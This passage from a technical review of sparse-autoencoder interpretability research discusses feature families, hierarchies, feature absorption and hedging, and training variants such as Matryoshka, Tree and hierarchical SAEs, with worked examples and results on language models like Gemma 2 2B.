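| Astronomy | 9,216 | 7 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 5 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 5 | 3.50 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 7 | 1.22 | 41% |

The astronomy ratios fit the expected pattern, in which children occur with their parent but seldom with each other. The largest machine-learning SAE does not fit it well, because its children occur with each other almost as often as with their parent. Yet this SAE has the highest share of latents in clean families, so a group can evidently have a good common description without being much of a hierarchy.

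Even a ratio well above one is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure always makes the more frequent latent the parent, and frequent latents overlap more with other latents. If latents fired independently, the ratio would be roughly the parent's frequency divided by a typical child's. A comparison with shuffled activations would show how much of the ratio comes from differences in frequency alone.

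Between 59% and 77% of latents fell outside clean families. O'Neill and colleagues judged the low-quality families to be mostly spurious, with no short description that covered their members. They found that the families they plotted did not form manifolds. Documents that activated only one member lay along a straight line, as expected from separate directions.

The team then looked for the families in the decoder weights. If family members had similar directions, reordering the latents should have revealed blocks of similar vectors, but two reordering methods found no meaningful blocks. This is evidence against families being clusters of directions. It is weaker evidence against a hierarchy, because a child's direction may represent only what distinguishes it from its parent. *Tree SAE* examined pairs of latents in an ordinary SAE in which one was active whenever the other was, and reports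 an average overlap of just 0.06 between their decoder directions, where 1 means identical. Some of those pairs may be unrelated, though, since the researchers selected them by activity alone.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried steering literature searches by changing latents in the embedding of a query. Another language model then had to identify which topic the change had strengthened or weakened. Changing single latents worked better than having a language model rewrite the query. Changing whole families was about as accurate as changing single latents, but it beat rewriting only when the aim was to weaken a topic. One possible reason is that weakening a topic means suppressing all its subtopics, whereas strengthening it doesn't require strengthening them all. The test shows that families can be useful for search, but not that the embedding model uses them, because the changes were made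 after the model had produced the embedding.

### When the parent has nothing to do with the child

*Tree SAE* objects to finding families by activity alone. Its name for the usual criterion is activation coverage, the share of a child's active tokens on which the parent is active too:

$$\text{coverage}(p,c) = \frac{\text{tokens on which } p \text{ and } c \text{ are both active}}{\text{tokens on which } c \text{ is active}}$$

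The paper gives a real example of an overly broad parent. This latent had no discernible meaning, was active on 20% of tokens, and had perfect coverage of most of the narrower latents the team could interpret. The faintly active parent mentioned earlier fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its supposed children fired on specific kinds of time expressions, while the unrelated one fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat".

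To exclude such pairs, *Tree SAE* adds a reconstruction condition, which requires both latents to help rebuild the child's concept. The researchers train a linear probe to distinguish tokens that activate the child from all other tokens. They treat the probe's direction, $\mathbf{d}_c^*$, as the true direction of the concept and compare it with the two decoder directions:

$$S(p,c) = \min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_c,\ \mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_p\big)$$

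Taking the smaller value means a good match for the child cannot make up for an unrelated parent. The political latent scored much lower than the two genuine time latents. In ordinary SAEs, pairs with higher coverage also tended to do better on the reconstruction condition.

The new condition is not enough by itself either. The probe for a Monday latent matched a latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", slightly better than it matched the time latent. Coverage is still needed to check that the parent is broad enough to include the child.

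However, $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ may not be the concept's true direction. The probe learns from the child latent's own activity, so if the SAE has divided a concept badly, the probe will reproduce the mistake.

The architecture built on these conditions, also called Tree SAE, arranges its latents in layers and assigns each one either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child can be active only when its parent is, which guarantees coverage. To encourage the reconstruction condition, the training loss adds up the error after each of the $L$ layers:

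$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t \Big\rVert_2^2$$

In a two-layer version, the first layer has to approximate the input $\mathbf{x}$ alone, and both layers have to approximate it together. A parent therefore has to reconstruct part of the input without its children, so its direction should point at least partly towards what they represent. During training, the method also moves inactive children to parents that are often active or reconstruct their inputs poorly.

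The researchers tested SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small. For each supposed parent-child pair, they checked whether both latents' decoder directions were among the five that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs produced substantially more pairs that passed than the ordinary SAE and two other designs. But this test measures almost exactly what the Tree SAE's loss optimizes. The researchers also acknowledge that some assigned pairs still violate the condition and that the rigid structure leaves many latents inactive.

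### Imposed hierarchies and multiple parents

Tree SAEs did poorly when another group tested them. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a toy dataset with 24 known features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. The Tree SAE correctly identified the parent of only two of the eight single-parent features. It could not succeed on the features with two parents because its design allows only one.

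The group then applied three checks to samples of parent-child links found in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The relation had to hold on new activations, the child had to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents contributed, and a language model had to judge the pair meaningful without knowing which method had produced it. All three checks were passed by 18.75% of the Tree SAE's links, compared with 40.63% of the links the group found in an ordinary SAE after training. The group's own method, AG-SAE, reached 69.56%.

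The first two checks resemble the criteria AG-SAE uses to choose its links, so the comparison favors AG-SAE. AG-SAE doesn't use the judgment of meaning to choose links, but that check gave a similar ranking. Among links with a single parent, 23% of the Tree SAE's passed, compared with 69% of the ordinary SAE's and 77% of AG-SAE's.

An earlier design had a similar problem. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent a concept such as "dog" with one direction for whether it applies and a separate low-dimensional region in which different points stand for different breeds. The architecture copies this structure, with a small general SAE and a more specialised SAE beneath each of its latents.

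*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this architecture on image models. Parents and children were consistently active together, as the design ensures, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. Enforcing this activity pattern therefore does not guarantee that an autoencoder finds a hierarchy of concepts.

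AG-SAE lets each latent have no parent, one or several. In Gemma 2 2B, 23.55% of the latents with at least one parent had more than one. A latent for appellants in lawsuits had three parents: one for appeals, one for forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and one for parties in litigation. All three parents were active together on 91% of the tokens that activated the child. The child was active on almost 99% of the tokens that activated all three parents, but on at most 38% of the tokens that activated any given parent.

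This fits the earlier observation that splitting is more complex than a tree. It also makes the child look much like a combination of its parents. Adding the child to its parents reduced the reconstruction error by about 6% of the error with no latents, so the child was not wholly redundant. It is harder to say whether the network has a separate feature for appellants, because training a sparse autoencoder itself favors latents for common combinations.

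### Network, data or autoencoder?

Latents can activate together because the things they represent occur together in the world. Bhalla and colleagues point out that raw co-activation mixes this kind of association with structure in the representation itself. The problem is especially serious for O'Neill and colleagues, who treated each abstract as a single example. Two topics that astronomers often discuss in the same abstract will appear linked even if the embedding model represents them independently. Counting keywords in the abstracts would probably produce some of the same families.

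Some of the structure also comes from the autoencoder's training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), researchers trained nine SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. About 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger SAEs, where narrow children tend to appear, overlapped less. Many of the unmatched latents fired more often than the shared ones, so a family could lose its parent as well as its children in another training run.

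Grandien and colleagues found that the overall size and depth of their hierarchies stayed stable across three training runs, though the same links may not have recurred. They built most of these hierarchies from co-activation. Five of the six kinds of SAE rarely produced more than two levels, if they produced a hierarchy at all. Each kind had similar strengths and weaknesses across three image encoders, which suggests that the difficulties come mostly from SAE training.

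One of their examples does suggest that the grouping comes from the network. An SAE trained on CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, had a broad latent covering swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These have little in common visually, but English uses "pool" for both swimming pools and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's language training. The same SAE placed angels among the birds, probably because of their wings. Grandien and colleagues also found groups whose members merely tended to appear together.

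If a parent-child pattern recurs on new inputs and in separately trained SAEs, we can reasonably conclude that the network's activations contain the information needed to draw both distinctions. Showing that the network uses the relation between parent and child requires an intervention. Shen and colleagues strengthened and suppressed individual latents for the first letters of words and found larger effects with AG-SAE than with an ordinary SAE, but this did not test the links between latents. A parent and child could activate together whether the network first detects the broad category and then refines it or computes the two independently.

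## Why parent latents fail to fire: toy models and altered training

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so when a broad latent fails to fire on some of its cases, the SAE alone can't show why. Researchers have built toy models whose features they chose, so that they can compare every latent with those features. They have also trained SAEs differently to see whether broad latents then fire on the cases they missed.

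### How absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues proved that feature absorption, in which a child latent takes over some of its parent's cases, can reduce an SAE's training loss. Take two perpendicular directions of length one, $\mathbf{w}_1$ for the parent and $\mathbf{w}_2$ for the child. The child never occurs without the parent, so the input $\mathbf{x}$ is always $\mathbf{0}$, $\mathbf{w}_1$ or $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$. The SAE has two latents:

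$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mathbf{w}_1 - \delta\mathbf{w}_2)\cdot\mathbf{x}\big), \qquad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{w}_1$$

$$f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_2\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{w}_2 + \delta\mathbf{w}_1$$

The number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). As it grows, the child's presence suppresses latent 1 more strongly, and latent 2 supplies the missing part of the parent's direction. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%:

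| Input | Share of inputs | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 | $\mathbf{0}$ |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 0 | $\mathbf{w}_1$ |
| Parent and child | 5% | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2 + \delta\mathbf{w}_1 = \mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$ |

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty favors one value over another. The mean total activation is

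$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

which falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Part of this saving comes from letting $\mathbf{d}_2$ grow longer, which SAEs with fixed decoder lengths rule out. If we multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector, the total still falls, but only to about 0.27.

At $\delta = 1$, latent 1 fires for "parent without child", although its decoder direction still points exactly along the parent. Someone who looked only at that direction or at the latent's top-activating inputs would see nothing wrong.

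Fixing the number of latents that can be active in an SAE creates a similar incentive. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *C2R* that covering parent and child with one latent frees a place for another latent. In the worked example, this benefit appears only at full absorption, because latent 1 stays slightly active at any smaller $\delta$.

Shi and colleagues note that the proof compares solutions only within one family of encoders and decoders, so it does not show that the best possible SAE would absorb features.

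Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE with four latents on four features that had perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, still on 5% of inputs. With these proportions, which are the same as in the worked example, the SAE learned the solution with full absorption. The latents for the two independent features were unaffected. Only the pattern of co-occurrence had changed, so it must have caused the absorption.

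Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied across inputs, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 on a typical input containing both features, and did not fire when the parent was somewhat weaker. Even an imperfect hierarchy can produce some absorption. In a variant where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

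### The "starts with S" latent

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a spelling task, because the first letter of every word is known. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and had it give the first letter of another word. In a public SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S tokens it detects, is 0.81.

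But latent 6510 does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects its first letter. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on other variants of "short". The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe's direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

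The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues report that zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The information that "short" starts with S therefore passes through this latent, specifically through its component along the probe's direction.

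To measure how common this is, the team looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but every latent for that letter missed. They counted a token as absorbed if removing latents singled out one other latent that was partly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

Average absorption rates reached about 35% and were higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

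The measure probably misses some absorption, since it ignores parent latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. But the team set its thresholds by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that it has no estimate of false positives. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token. The 35% rate therefore applies only to spelling under one procedure, and rates for other hierarchies could be quite different.

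### Matryoshka SAEs

If absorption comes from the training objective, changing the objective should reduce it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed an SAE named after nested Russian dolls. It has to rebuild the input several times, first from a small subset of its latents and then from larger subsets that contain the earlier ones. Apart from a term that revives inactive latents, the loss is

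$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $M$ is the set of subset sizes, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The early latents have to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ reasonably well by themselves, which favors broad features.

The worked example shows why this protects parents. Suppose latent 1 alone forms the inner subset. When parent and child are both present, the inner reconstruction is $(1-\delta)\mathbf{w}_1$, and its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) doubles the error from 1 to 2, because latent 2 is outside the inner subset and cannot supply the parent's direction. The added error outweighs the reduction in activation unless the sparsity penalty is strong.

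Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a toy model whose features formed a tree. In an ordinary SAE, a parent latent stopped firing whenever one of its children was present. The Matryoshka SAE kept the parents active and recovered feature directions close to the true ones.

They found similar behaviour in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. The corresponding latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but it still had a latent for female names that did not have these gaps.

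On Gemma 2 2B, the team used Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and inner subsets of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. These SAEs showed much less absorption than ordinary SAEs and were better for detecting concepts from a few latents and for erasing chosen concepts, but their reconstruction was somewhat worse. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, an online summary of the work, the language model predicted text about equally well from either kind of SAE's reconstructions.

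Jin and colleagues found a clearer drawback to Matryoshka SAEs when they compared five designs on the same model. The Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and splitting, but they were the only ones whose reconstructions made the model's predictions worse. The researchers propose leaving the latents unnested and penalizing pairs with similar decoder directions, more heavily if the latents are strongly active across a batch of inputs. In the worked example, this penalty is zero when there is no absorption, because the two directions are then perpendicular, and it rises with $\delta$. It lowered absorption without harming reconstruction, but the Matryoshka SAEs still had less absorption. They acknowledge that the penalty could also suppress distinct features whose true directions are similar. This matters for families because a real parent and child may well share part of their direction.

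A Matryoshka SAE also only orders its latents from broad to narrow, without specifying which latent is the parent of which. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't ensure that the same features recur in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

### The hedging objection

The inner subsets of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect small SAEs, and *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. This hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than from sparsity, which causes absorption. Representing two features imperfectly can produce less error than representing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

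The same two features illustrate this. Suppose there is only one latent, which fires at strength 1 whenever the parent is present. If its decoder vector is $\mathbf{w}_1$, it misses the child completely on 5% of inputs, for a mean squared error of 0.05. If the vector is $\mathbf{w}_1 + c\,\mathbf{w}_2$, the error is

$$0.20\,c^2 + 0.05\,(1-c)^2$$

The error is smallest, at 0.04, when $c = 0.2$, the probability that the child is present given the parent. The latent therefore does better by always including a little of the child. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on features with these frequencies, the child's share was about a quarter of the parent's. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because mixing in the child does not make the latent fire more often. Hedging also occurred with features that tend to exclude each other, where the latent for one included a negative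 amount of the other.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones picked up, their decoder directions should have shifted along the new latents' directions. They shifted more than the researchers would expect from random directions. In one case, the existing latent that shifted most along the direction of a new latent for stylesheets in web pages was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which links stylesheets and other files to a page.

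Hedging was far more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, though it still occurred at 65,536. The innermost subset used by Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, which falls in the severe range. A parent latent protected from absorption may therefore fire on the right inputs while its direction includes parts of its children's directions.

Chanin and colleagues suggest balancing absorption against hedging. Absorption makes the parent latent's encoder respond negatively to the child, while hedging makes it respond positively. Giving the inner reconstructions less weight in the loss should let the two effects partly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner reconstruction produced nearly perfect latents.

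On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five nested subsets and weighted each one about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. This version did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting and on most tests of finding or changing concepts, and its absorption stayed low. Heavier inner weights did better on one test of removing unwanted correlations, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They also showed that a single set of weights cannot always cancel both faults for every feature.

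### Learning the links during training

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, went further and made parent-child links part of the training. Their Hierarchical SAE consists of several SAEs of increasing size, trained together. Each latent in a larger SAE has at most one parent in the next smaller one. An extra loss term penalizes the difference between what a parent adds to its reconstruction and what its children add together to theirs:

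$$\Big\lVert f_p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_p - \sum_{c} f_c(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_c \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The sum runs over the children $c$ of parent $p$. During training, the method also sometimes replaces the parent's contribution with the combined contribution of its children. Every 5,000 steps, it reassigns each latent to the most similar candidate parent, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which get no parent.

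On Gemma 2 2B, one such tree starts with a latent for time, which divides into daily and longer timescales. The daily branch divides into latents for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of a day such as morning. Luo and colleagues compared their method with separately trained SAEs whose latents they linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. Parents and children in the Hierarchical SAE were active together more consistently, and a language model judged more of its parent-child pairs meaningful.

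The first result is partly a product of the loss, which directly rewards agreement between parents and children. The language model's judgement is better evidence, since the method does not optimize for it. Luo and colleagues also report that inputs activating sibling latents lie close together in the model's activation space, which they take as a sign that the hierarchy exists in the model. But the method assigns siblings to the same parent because their encoder directions resemble that parent's, so we should expect some clustering.

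The Hierarchical SAE also reduced absorption at larger sizes. At 16,384 latents, it scored 0.922 on a benchmark where higher is better, against 0.844 for an ordinary SAE, with almost the same reconstruction quality. At 2,048 latents, where ordinary SAEs show little absorption, it had no advantage. The improvement may occur because parent and child belong to different SAEs, each with its own sparsity penalty, so silencing the parent doesn't save an activation in the child's SAE.

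Feature splitting does not by itself show that a language model contains a hierarchy, though Luo and colleagues treat it as direct evidence of one. Shi and colleagues describe a toy example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data consisted of two round clusters with no finer structure. A random set of 1,000 latents still achieved a lower combined reconstruction and sparsity loss than the best set of two.

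### A different kind of absorption

HiPACE uses the word "absorption" for something close to the opposite. In the absorption described so far, the child latent remains and the parent latent fails to fire on some cases. Zhang asks when it is optimal for an SAE to keep only the parent and drop the children.

In Zhang's toy model, each active child contributes the shared parent direction plus a part of its own of size $\alpha$. With $k$ children active, representing each one exactly costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active latent. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$, plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$ for the missing details. The parent alone is cheaper when

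$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If $\alpha^2$ is 0.25, for example, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. With one active child, dropping the parent never helps. This limits the theory's reach, because sibling features such as "apple" and "banana" rarely apply to the same word.

Zhang tested the idea on SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using families of nouns from WordNet. He measured how much better the decoder directions matched a family's shared direction than the directions of its individual members. As predicted, this gap was smaller where the estimated boundary was higher, with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11 on held-out families, after adjusting for family size. None of 500 random regroupings of the members gave a result as strong, so family membership seems to matter.

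But Zhang had registered a different measure in advance, based on which latent fired most strongly on each word. It gave a correlation of +0.41, whereas the theory predicted a negative one. In another experiment, adding a parent direction to the model's activations raised the scores of words for the parent category, but so did adding a child direction. The families therefore correspond to something that can affect the model's output, but the experiment does not distinguish parent from child.

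### Where the true hierarchy is unknown

Toy models are useful for establishing causes because researchers can change the correlations, the number of latents or the loss while holding everything else fixed. Absorption and hedging can arise in these models even when every feature is a clean, separate direction. In a language model, researchers don't know how many features there are, whether their directions are perpendicular, or which ones form hierarchies.

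Even the "starts with S" case depends on a category that people supplied. The probe finds one direction that works for many words beginning with S, which makes a separate feature plausible. But removing part of the "short" latent would have the same effect if the model stored all its information about "short", including its spelling, as one unit.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) questions whether absorbing latents are really children. Across 31 SAEs, it identified 7,067 latents that absorb first-letter information, and none lay below its parent in the paper's ordering of concepts. In one example, a latent for "st" took over cases from a latent for "s". The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other.

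This is less damaging to the toy picture than it sounds, at least if one latent counts as below another only when it fires on a subset of the other's tokens. An absorbing latent must fire on some tokens where the parent latent does not, so it would fail that test even if the underlying concepts were perfectly nested. The paper's other finding is harder to dismiss. Across SAEs, the absorption rate hardly correlates with the share of a letter's tokens that the parent latent misses (0.15), but it correlates strongly with the share that the parent misses and another latent associated with the letter fires on (0.95). A parent latent's failure to fire on some of a letter's tokens is therefore not enough to diagnose absorption.

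Hedging is just as hard to diagnose without knowing the network's own features. Shi and colleagues point out that networks sometimes merge correlated features, and a latent that mixes those features then describes the network correctly. They also point out that the nesting in Matryoshka SAEs imposes a hierarchy in advance, so it cannot show that the model uses one.
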